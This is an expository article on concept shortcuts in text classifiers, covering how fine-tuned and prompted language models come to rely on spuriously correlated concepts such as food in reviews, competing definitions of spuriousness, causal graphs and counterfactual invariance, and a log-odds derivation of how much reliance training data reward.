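# Concept shortcuts in text classifiers and counterfactual invariance criteria

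## Text classifiers, concepts and shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and assigns it a label from a fixed list. People use classifiers to sort news articles by topic and to separate favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones. Aarab (2026) notes in *BTZSC* that they are also used to recognise emotions in mental health support systems. The label is the answer the program should give. Often the list has only two labels, such as positive and negative for a review.

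A classifier can give the right label for a bad reason. If most of the training reviews that mention food are favourable, the classifier may learn to treat any mention of food as a sign of praise. It will then label most reviews that mention food correctly but mislabel many of the unfavourable ones. Researchers call this kind of reliance a shortcut, or a concept shortcut when the classifier relies on something the text is about rather than on particular words.

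### How a classifier arrives at a label

Most classifiers compute a predicted probability between 0 and 1 for each label, and these probabilities add up to 1. A review that gets 0.93 for positive and 0.07 for negative is labeled positive. Such reviews aren't guaranteed to be positive 93% of the time, but the probability carries more information than the label. For example, a small change to the text may lower the probability to 0.60 without changing the label.

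The probabilities depend on the program's parameters, and ordinary training chooses these parameters to make the average error on a set of labelled examples as small as possible. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give a formula for it that amounts to

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta) + \dots + L_n(\theta)}{n}$$

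where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\hat{\theta}$ for the choice of them that makes the average smallest, $n$ for the number of training texts and $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on the $i$-th text, a penalty for a bad prediction. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label: a probability of 0.9 costs 0.105, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.303. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step in whatever direction lowers the average. Any feature that helps to predict the label on those $n$ examples will do, whether or not it bears on the question. The method also assumes that the texts the classifier meets in use come from the same distribution as the training texts.

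People now usually build a text classifier by fine-tuning a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text, such as Google's BERT (2018). They add a small output layer that produces one score per label, then continue training the model on their own labelled examples. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompts to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tasks. The small models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency. The accuracy comparison may be out of date because newer commercial models have appeared, but the lower cost helps explain why small fine-tuned classifiers are still used.

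A large language model can also classify text without any change to its parameters. The user writes a few labelled examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. This is called in-context learning or few-shot learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, tested it with as many examples as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a sentiment prompt contains short texts with their labels, such as "The service was slow, and the food was cold" with the label negative, and ends with a new text whose label is blank.

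The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To turn this into a classification, one keeps only the label words and rescales, as in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026):

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{p_{+}}{p_{+} + p_{-}}$$

Here $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word; with more labels, the denominator has a term for each. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "positive", 0.10 to "negative" and the rest to other words. The predicted probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. Valdes Gonzalez points out that these probabilities can be hard to get in practice, because commercial services often return only the answer, or a stand-in for the probability that cannot be compared between providers.

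### The Thai steak

*Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the concept shortcut with a few reviews. In the training data, one positive review recommends some fast-food burgers and another praises a bar's salsa. The negative reviews, a lukewarm one of an airport and a complaint about a business that had closed, don't mention food. The classifier then labels a new review positive, even though it begins "The Thai steak is overdressed and underwhelming." The words "Thai steak" never occurred in training, so the classifier cannot have tied them to a label, but the new review shares the concept of food with the positive training reviews.

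This review shows what a concept shortcut would look like, but a single review is weak evidence of one. The same customer says that another dish "looked delicious", and the word "delicious" alone might mislead a classifier even if the concept of food had no influence on it. To establish a concept shortcut, Zhou, Xu and colleagues had to average over thousands of reviews.

Here, a concept is a property of a text's content that many different wordings can express, such as food, price or the gender of the person a biography describes. A shortcut based on a single word is easier to remove than one based on a concept. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted the word "honestly" in reviews, more often the higher the rating, and anyone who suspects such a shortcut can delete the word. Deleting words can't reliably remove a food shortcut, because no list of food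 words is complete. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues masked the ten words most closely tied to each concept, the shortcut usually weakened but did not disappear.

Style is how a text expresses its content. Zhou, Tang and colleagues give the example of a beer review that praises the drink's balance and mouthfeel. They rewrite it in the style of Shakespeare, with the phrase "A brew of wondrous balance", and the content stays much the same. To add a concept instead, they put a remark about the beer's aroma in front of the review. This changes the content but not the verdict on the mouthfeel, which the classifier has to predict.

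A syntactic pattern is a way of arranging words, regardless of their topic. The standard examples come from natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. A classifier that equates shared words with entailment will get this pair wrong, and would make the same mistake if the sentences were about bankers.

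The line between words and concepts is not sharp. Zhou, Tang and colleagues also opened each review with a sentence about where it was written, naming a country more often for high ratings and a city more often for low ones. They class this as a word-occurrence shortcut, but by the definition above "names a country" is a concept, and their result supports that reading. None of the countries and cities in the test reviews had appeared in training, yet BERT's accuracy on five-point Yelp ratings fell from 65.0% when the pattern held to 38.1% when they reversed it, so the classifier must have learned something more general than a list of names.

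### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

In a collection of reviews, those that mention food may tend to be positive. This correlation exists in the data whether or not anyone trains a model on it. A correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if it is not due to the feature's bearing on the label. A trained model has a shortcut if its predictions depend on a spuriously correlated feature.

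A feature can correlate with a label in the training data without the model using it as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MultiNLI, a large collection of inference examples. In it, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent (an odds ratio of 2.86). This correlation does not show whether a model trained on the collection uses the word. To find out, they edited suspect features out of the texts and measured how much the predicted probability changed. One feature, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither of the two models they tested depended on it.

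Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier showed in 2014 that negation and word overlap are strong predictors of the label in an inference dataset called SICK. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), who cite that result in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to make sense of the task. It labelled about 67% of one standard test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" had become signs of contradiction. (In a later count, reported in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), "nobody is" always appeared with that label.) Poliak, Naradowsky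 and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also used only the hypotheses and did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built a test set of sentence pairs on which word overlap and similar rules give the wrong answer. Four models with high scores on the usual test mostly got fewer than 10% of these pairs right, when guessing would have got half. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, combined such findings with similar ones from image recognition and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

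### Why a good test score proves little

The usual way to test a classifier is to split the labelled data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Because the split is random, every correlation in the training part also appears in the test part. Suppose 1,000 test reviews are distributed as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions food | 450 | 50 |
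| Does not mention food | 50 | 450 |

Suppose also that in each of the four cells, one review in five is so ironic or mixed that its wording gives the classifier no usable sign of the author's opinion. Three classifiers would then get the scores shown below, first on these reviews and then on 1,000 reviews with the correlation reversed, where 450 of the 500 food reviews are negative and 450 of the other 500 are positive.

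| How the classifier decides | Same correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| By food alone | 90% | 10% |
| By opinion, and by a coin toss where the opinion is unclear | 90% | 90% |
| By opinion, and by food where the opinion is unclear | 98% | 82% |

The ordinary test cannot distinguish a classifier that uses only food from one that uses opinion and guesses at random when the opinion is unclear. A classifier that uses opinion when it is clear and food otherwise scores highest, since it gets all 800 clear reviews and 180 of the 200 unclear ones right. An engineer who chose the classifier with the best test score would therefore choose one that uses the shortcut. Ordinary training tends to favour the same classifier because it minimises average error. A larger test set from the same source would only give the same percentages more precisely.

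Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this point with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A small neural network classified new pictures of the same sort very accurately, which it could have done by at least three rules: using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. When position no longer predicted the correct answer, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had been using position.

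A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a classifier is later used on. The relevant shift here is a change in how often a concept goes with a label, and complete reversal is an extreme case. In the invented example, if a share $a$ of the reviews fits the old pattern, the classifier that falls back on food scores $0.8 + 0.2a$ and the one that tosses coins scores 0.9. Falling back on food is therefore more accurate on average as long as more than half of the reviews fit the pattern. It is less accurate on the 50 negative food reviews in the first table, where it gets 40 right and the coin-tosser is expected to get 45. Those reviews are only 5% of the total, so they have little effect on the average.

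Experiments with real texts show the same collapse, though its size varies widely. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Amazon readers found a book review helpful, after planting a marker word that usually agreed with the label. Accuracy was 81.4% when the marker still usually agreed with the label and 11.7% when it always disagreed. They also added actors' names to film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly to favourable ones and Adam Sandler mostly to unfavourable ones. Accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the label, 75.9% with no name added and 57.4% when the name disagreed. Both cues are artificial, and the team trained only the last layer of the model, so these results are weak evidence of how large the drop would be in ordinary use. Their experiment on biographies comes closer to testing a natural concept. In training, the gender of the person described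 mostly matched the stereotype of the profession. When they reversed that correlation, accuracy averaged 43.35% over ten pairs of professions, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Causal graphs and the text that might have been

Reversed test data reveal a shortcut through its effect on accuracy. A more direct approach is to ask whether the prediction for a given review would have been different if the review had not mentioned food, which is a causal question. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that an arrow from A to B means that A may cause B, while a missing arrow means that A does not cause B, which is a stronger claim. A dashed line marks a correlation with some other source, such as a common cause.

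For the reviews, let $Z$ be the concept (1 if the review mentions food, 0 if it does not), $Y$ the reviewer's verdict, $X$ the text and $f(X)$ the classifier's prediction. Arrows run from $Z$ and $Y$ to $X$, because both the subject and the verdict affect what the reviewer writes, and another runs from $X$ to $f(X)$. A dashed line, rather than an arrow, connects $Z$ and $Y$, on the assumption that mentioning food does not affect the verdict. Feder and colleagues draw the same graph for a classifier that predicts diagnoses from hospital notes. The diagnosis and the hospital's house style both affect the note, and some hospitals see more of the disease than others. A classifier can therefore improve its predictions by using formatting that has no medical meaning, but this stops working at a new hospital.

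An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves unchanged everything that the variable does not affect. Sorting the data by that variable is different. Reviews that mention food tend to be about restaurants and the others about airports and shoe shops, so the two groups differ in much besides food. Intervening on $Z$, here whether a review mentions food, means imagining the same customer, with the same verdict, writing with food or without it. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write $X(z)$ for the text we would have seen had $Z$ been set to $z$, with all else fixed. The two texts here are $X(1)$, with food, and $X(0)$, without it, and the classifier's predictions for them are $f(X(1))$ and $f(X(0))$.

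The Thai steak review mentions food, so it is $X(1)$. Its counterpart $X(0)$ is what the same disappointed customer would have written without mentioning food, perhaps about the waiter. Nobody can observe that text, so researchers substitute edited texts. Some edits are easy. When the concept is cuisine, changing one word can be enough, as in Veitch and colleagues' example of changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food". It is harder to add or remove food without changing anything else. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT add food to an unhappy review of a zoo, it added a sentence about "a small cafe with limited choices", which also introduced another complaint.

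## When a correlation between a concept and a label is spurious

So far, a correlation has counted as spurious if it does not come from the feature's relevance to the label. This is clear enough for food in reviews, since mentioning a dish is neither praise nor criticism. Negation is a harder case, because it helps determine whether one sentence contradicts another, yet researchers routinely list it as a spurious feature.

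In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal: it arose by chance, or some third thing drives both variables. Machine learning researchers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers the complaint was that the correlation does not carry over to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. (A paper could fall under several headings.)

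A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tide and the brightness of the night vary together because the phase of the moon governs both. Their correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it will still hold next year and could be used to predict the tide. Conversely, Feder and colleagues suggest that the word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. The word is a direct criticism, so nobody would call it a shortcut, even if its correlation with the rating changes from one kind of product to another.

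Ravuru and Srivastava avoid the question with a purely statistical definition. A feature $a$ is spuriously correlated with a label $y$ whenever

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

that is, whenever knowing the feature changes the probability of the label. "Delicious" meets this definition as easily as any mention of food. That does no harm in their work, where the definition only collects suspects for a later test of the model. Others have defended something very similar as a matter of principle.

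### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a task meant to test the understanding of language, no single feature should carry information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. With two labels, the condition is

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

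where $x_i$ records whether feature $i$, usually a word, occurs in the text. Any departure from 0.5 is then a spurious correlation, whatever the word means.

Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually goes with praise, but it can also be negated, metaphorical or sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone but by how the words combine. A classifier that treats "amazing" as positive has learned how often reviewers use the word sincerely, which is a fact about reviewers rather than about English. Gardner and colleagues grant that this fact is useful if the only goal is to label film reviews accurately, but their definition is meant for people who want to know whether a machine understands what it reads.

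They also offer a model of how such correlations get into a dataset. Someone draws reviews from a balanced source, but on meeting a negative review that contains "amazing", throws it back with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

which is 52.6% if the collector throws back one such review in ten and 66.7% if it is one in two. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to one half. It only makes smaller deviations detectable. At the usual 5% level, a word that occurs 100 times must go with one label about 58.2% of the time before the deviation is significant, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times 50.8% is enough.

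With a much stricter threshold, Gardner and colleagues still found significant deviations in SNLI, a large inference dataset, for neutral words such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". They then gave single words, with no other text, to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model's probability for the label was between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points higher for the first group. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are so unnatural that this result may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

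The argument from context also applies to combinations of words, which makes it hard to limit. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. A classifier can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". By the same reasoning, pairs of words are spurious too, and so are triples. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to "simple" features and admit that the choice of what counts as simple is somewhat arbitrary.

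Schwartz and Stanovsky also deny that balance is desirable. They argue that writers leave most of the context unsaid and readers fill it in with defaults, such as that people are happy when they receive a gift. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand very little. This seems right, and it means that a correlation can have exceptions without being a defect in the data.

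### Pizza, sushi and a negated verb

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines the proposal with a toy grammar. Every sentence has three parts, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / delicious". The subject names a dish, the linking phrase is plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't"), and the closing phrase is favourable ("delicious") or unfavourable ("disappointing"). The sentiment of the sentence depends on the linking and closing phrases, not on the dish.

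A parameter $\alpha$, between −1 and 1, controls how often each dish goes with each sentiment. Pizza with positive sentiment and sushi with negative sentiment each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the other two combinations each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 40% | 10% |
| Sushi | 10% | 40% |

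A sentence about pizza is positive with probability 0.40/0.50, or 80%. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of any sentence. A classifier that relies on the dish will do badly wherever reviewers prefer sushi, which corresponds to a negative $\alpha$ in the grammar.

Two more parameters control negation. A share $\beta_+$ of the positive sentences uses a favourable adjective without negation ("was delicious"), and the rest negate an unfavourable one ("wasn't disappointing"). A share $\beta_-$ of the negative sentences uses an unfavourable adjective without negation, and the rest negate a favourable one ("wasn't delicious"). If both shares are 0.9, a tenth of the sentences of each kind contain negation.

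| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Plain link | 45% | 45% |
| Negated link | 5% | 5% |

Half of the negated sentences and half of the plain ones are positive, so negation by itself does not predict sentiment. But adding or removing a negation always reverses the sentiment.

The grammar shows that a feature can correlate with the label even when the label does not depend on it. A feature with no correlation can still affect the label through its meaning in the sentence, so changing it may change the right answer. The grammar also shows how strict Gardner and colleagues' requirement is. At the second setting, "delicious" still goes with positive sentiment 90% of the time. To remove both that correlation and the one with negation, both $\beta$s must be exactly one half, so that people say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Real language can fail to meet this condition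 even if no annotator is biased.

Eisenstein stipulates that the dish has no effect on the sentiment. The example proves that correlation can exist without dependence, but it does not help us tell whether a label depends on a correlated concept in a real collection of reviews. Knowing where correlations without dependence come from helps with that.

### Confounding, selection and features that the label generates

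Veitch and colleagues describe two sources of spurious correlation, and Grunenwald and colleagues add a third. As before, $Y$ is the label and $Z$ is the concept.

Confounding means that a common cause $U$ affects both the label $Y$ and the concept $Z$, written $Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$. Suppose the label is whether readers voted a review helpful, the concept is whether the review is favourable, and the common cause is the product category. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews may be more willing to vote a review helpful. To use invented figures, suppose 80% of book reviews are favourable and 80% are helpful, both figures are 40% for clothes, and the two properties are independent within each category. In an equal mixture of book and clothes reviews, 67% of the favourable reviews are helpful, compared with 50% of the unfavourable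 ones.

Selection occurs when the concept $Z$ and the label $Y$ both affect whether an example enters the dataset ($Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow Z$, where $S = 1$ for the examples included). Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, and half of each are excellent. If all the comedies get enough reviews but only the excellent horror films do, the dataset contains 50 horror films, all excellent, and 100 comedies, half of them excellent. Genre and quality are therefore correlated in the dataset, although they were unrelated in the full list.

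The third source is a concept that the label causes ($Y \rightarrow Z$). Suppose a website asks customers who have just given five stars which dish they would recommend, and asks customers who have just given one star what went wrong with the service. Favourable reviews will then mention food more often because of the rating. The marker word that Grunenwald and colleagues planted in book reviews imitates this process.

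Calling this last correlation non-causal stretches the term, since the rating causes the mention of food just as it causes the word "delicious". An arrow from the label to a feature is therefore not enough to distinguish a shortcut from a genuine sign of the reviewer's opinion. The correlation with food is spurious here because it comes from the website's questionnaire, and another website may ask different questions.

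Sources of spurious correlation differ in what would remove the correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling, using pictures of birds as examples. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfect sample would show them against it, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Similarly, a complete list of films would remove the correlation between horror and quality, but a complete archive of reviews would still contain upbeat book lovers. In natural text it is often hard to tell which process produced a correlation, which is why Grunenwald and colleagues planted their cues artificially. Several processes may also operate at once.

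### Which came first, the text or the label

In a causal task, the text brings about the label, as when readers vote on whether a review helped them. In an anti-causal task, the label shapes the text, as when a customer has a star rating in mind and writes a review to explain it. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) give the rule of thumb that whichever came first is usually the cause, provided the other was produced in response to it. They class linguists' tagging of words as causal and the identification of an author's attributes as anti-causal. Predicting intention from text is anti-causal if writers state their intention before they write, but causal if other people label it after reading the text.

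Researchers disagree about the causal direction in sentiment classification. Jin and colleagues call review sentiment anti-causal, meaning that the sentiment causes the text, whereas Eisenstein's grammar treats the text as the cause because an annotator has to read a sentence to label it. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to determine the direction for each review. They scored the sentiment of every sentence, then compared the star rating with the average for all the sentences and with the average for just the most intense sentence and the last one. Psychologists have found that quick judgements of an experience follow its peak and its end. Lyu and colleagues therefore assumed that a rating close to the peak-and-end average came before the text, and that a rating close to the overall average came out of the writing. By this measure, the text came first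 in 56% of the Yelp reviews, 54% of the Amazon reviews and 39% of the app reviews.

These figures are weak evidence for a real mixture, because nobody asked the reviewers and a measure that tracked nothing might also give figures near one half. They do show that the direction is not obvious even for the most familiar task in the field.

The causal direction matters because it determines how to test whether a correlation is spurious. In Eisenstein's grammar, one can ask whether the sentiment would change if the word changed. This test is useless in an anti-causal task. Editing "delicious" to "disgusting" in a finished review doesn't change the customer's rating, so by that test every word would be irrelevant to the rating. Eisenstein notes that one must instead ask whether the feature would have been different if the label had been. "Delicious" would have been different, but food normally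 would not, except on a website with a questionnaire like the one above.

### Purely spurious correlations

Veitch and colleagues define a special case that fits both kinds of task. They divide a text into parts, according to what affects what. One part, which they write $X_Z^{\perp}$, is whatever the concept $Z$ does not influence. The association between concept and label is purely spurious if

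$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$$

where the free-standing $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words: for someone who already knows the concept and the part of the text that the concept leaves untouched, the rest of the text contains no further information about the label.

In the toy grammar, the dish is the concept, and the linking phrase and adjective are the part it does not affect. Together, the phrase and adjective determine the sentiment, so the dish adds no information about it and the association between pizza and praise is purely spurious. The definition fails when the concept also changes wording that matters for the label, as often happens in real reviews.

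Veitch and colleagues expect that changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" in a review should not change how helpful the review is. If favourable reviews get more helpfulness votes only because they are more often about books, the correlation between sentiment and votes is purely spurious. But an enthusiastic customer may also write a longer, more detailed review, and readers find detail helpful. In that case sentiment affects the text, and the text affects the votes. The correlation then comes partly from the mix of products and partly from the added detail. A classifier that ignored everything sentiment influences would also ignore this detail, although detail is useful on any website.

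Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings to all films than fans of horror do, which is ordinary confounding. Whether a classifier may use genre depends on its purpose. A website that wants to forecast its own members' ratings has good reason to use genre, but a studio that wants to know what a particular reviewer thought does not, because the classifier would predict a lower rating for a warm review just because the film was horror. Veitch and colleagues leave this decision to the analyst.

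Genre can also matter in combination with other features of a review. Veitch and colleagues suppose that the actor Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres. His name and the genre may each be of little use alone for predicting the rating, but together they are quite informative. Because the name helps predict the rating once the genre is known, the association between genre and rating is not purely spurious.

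Negation in natural language inference is the hardest case. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example in which the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the label depends on the negation by the causal test. Yet part of the correlation between negation and the contradiction label comes from crowd workers' habit of negating a sentence to contradict it. Feder and colleagues observe that the correlation does not appear in text produced under more natural conditions.

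Joshi and colleagues conclude that both processes operate at the same time. Only the extra negation that comes from the workers' habit, rather than from what the sentences mean, is spurious. Deleting the word "not" can't remove just that extra negation, because a classifier needs the word to get the answer right, and goes wrong only when it treats the word as sufficient by itself.

Most people would object to a classifier that treated "wasn't" as a sign of displeasure, but not to one that treated "disappointing" that way. Neither of the general criteria captures this difference. Under Gardner and colleagues' definition, "not" and "amazing" are both spurious. In Eisenstein's grammar, the linking phrase and the adjective have the same status, since changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concedes that singling out negation needs a further principle and tentatively suggests that,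 across many tasks, each feature should be directly informative about only a few labels.

### Who decides

Eisenstein's main conclusion is that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the language and of how the data were produced. In the toy grammar, if $\alpha$ is 0.6 and both $\beta$s are 0.8, a sentence with "pizza" is positive 80% of the time, and so is a sentence with a favourable adjective. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious, but counting words and labels cannot show this because the difference lies in what the words mean.

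Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the purpose of the task as well as on meaning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation as spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task as intended, and accepts that the same feature can therefore be spurious for one task and relevant for another. If the aim is to sort birds by habitat rather than anatomy, the water in the background is the relevant feature and the shape of the bird is the shortcut.

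One can object that this makes "spurious" too flexible a term. Bell and Wang complain that papers appeal to relevance without defining it, so that a judgement about the developer's wishes is treated as a property of the data. Two analysts may disagree about genre, or about whether the text or the rating came first, and no dataset can settle the disagreement. Gardner and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because anyone can check it by counting, but it classifies "amazing" as spurious along with "pizza".

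With data from several sources, a training method can learn to rely less on a correlation that is strong on one website and weak on another, without anyone naming the concept. Grunenwald and colleagues study a method of this kind. It still requires judgement, because someone has to choose sources between which the shortcut varies. The link between "boring" and a low rating may also vary from source to source, so variation alone doesn't show that a correlation is spurious. Grunenwald and colleagues report that in earlier work on language inference, such a method helped little when the sources were natural genres of text, and did better when researchers built the sources around a bias they already knew about.

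A better argument for trusting stability comes from Eisenstein, who points out that how often people say something changes readily from one setting to another, while what the words mean hardly changes. Reviewers in another city may dislike pizza, but "delicious" will still be praise. If so, correlations that rest on meaning will mostly survive a distribution shift and others mostly will not, so the causal and practical senses of "spurious" will usually agree. This argument doesn't test whether a particular concept's correlation is spurious, and it relies on knowledge about language.

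The knowledge required may be modest. Eisenstein asks only for partial claims, for example that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors it names, rather than a complete causal model of how people write. Even these partial claims have exceptions. Joshi and colleagues treat the title "Titanic" as irrelevant to sentiment, but they also mention the sentence "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", in which the sentiment depends on the title.

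## How a classifier comes to rely on a concept

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps predict the label, including a mention of food. In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how much such a mention should change the prediction.

### What the training data reward

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, analyse a task with two labels. They split each text into the concept $S$ (the $Z$ of the causal graph above) and the content relevant to the label, $X_Y$. In a biography, $S$ might be the person's gender, which shows in names and pronouns, and $X_Y$ might be a description of the person's work. They assume that $S$ and $X_Y$ are independent given the label. For reviews, this means that favourable reviews express praise in the same ways whether or not they mention food, and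 so do unfavourable reviews with complaints.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of label 1 is

$$P(Y=1 \mid x_Y, s) = \frac{P(Y=1)\,P(x_Y, s \mid Y=1)}{P(x_Y, s)}$$

and label 0 has the same formula with 0 in place of 1. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator. Because of the independence assumption, $P(x_Y, s \mid Y)$ is the product of $P(x_Y \mid Y)$ and $P(s \mid Y)$, so the odds are

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x_Y, s)}{P(Y=0 \mid x_Y, s)} = \frac{P(Y=1)\,P(x_Y \mid Y=1)}{P(Y=0)\,P(x_Y \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(S=s \mid Y=1)}{P(S=s \mid Y=0)}$$

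The first fraction on the right is the odds of label 1 given the relevant content alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With $\text{logit}(p)$ for the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the result is

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid x_Y, s) = \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid x_Y) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(S=s \mid Y=1)}{P(S=s \mid Y=0)}$$

The best predictor on the training data therefore takes the prediction supported by the relevant content and adds a constant that depends only on the concept.

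Suppose food appears in 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. A mention of food then multiplies the odds of "positive" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the absence of food divides them by 4. In log-odds, $\lambda$ is 1.39 with food and −1.39 without. Now take a lukewarm complaint whose other content gives "positive" a probability of 0.40, or odds of 0.667. If the complaint is about a meal, the odds rise to 2.667, a probability of 0.73, and it is classified as positive. If it is about a pair of shoes, the odds fall to 0.167, a probability of 0.14, and it is classified as negative.

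These predictions are correct on the training data, where 73% of reviews with this content that mention food are positive. Predicting 0.73 for them gives an average log loss of 0.586, compared with 0.806 for a classifier that ignored food and predicted 0.40. If the correlation reversed, so that food appeared in 20% of positive and 80% of negative reviews, the correct prediction for the same review would be 0.14, but the trained classifier would still predict 0.73.

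A constant shift in log-odds changes the probability by an amount that depends on the other content. If the other content supports "positive" at 0.95, the prediction is 0.99 with food and 0.83 without, so the label is the same. In this example, food decides the label only when the other content supports "positive" at between 0.20 and 0.80. The best predictor thus behaves much like the most accurate classifier in the invented table of 1,000 reviews, which used food only when the opinion was unclear and otherwise followed the opinion.

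The concept's frequency matters less than the ratio of its rates in the two classes. If food appeared in 4% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones, a mention of it would still quadruple the odds that a review is positive, but its absence would hardly change them ($\lambda = -0.03$). A rare concept can therefore badly distort a classifier's predictions on the few texts that contain it while barely affecting average accuracy.

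The independence assumption rarely holds exactly. In the Adam Sandler example, his name counts in favour of a comedy and against a drama, so no single constant describes the effect of genre. Matton and colleagues use the formula to correct trained models by averaging predictions over edited texts. They also assume that the model has learned the true probabilities of its training data. The formula is best treated as a baseline that gives the amount of reliance the data alone would justify.

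### Why a sufficient signal does not prevent a shortcut

Classifiers often use shortcuts even when trained on data in which the relevant content determines the label. This baseline predicts no shortcut in that case, because $P(Y=1 \mid x_Y)$ is 0 or 1, so its log-odds are infinite and adding 1.39 doesn't change them.

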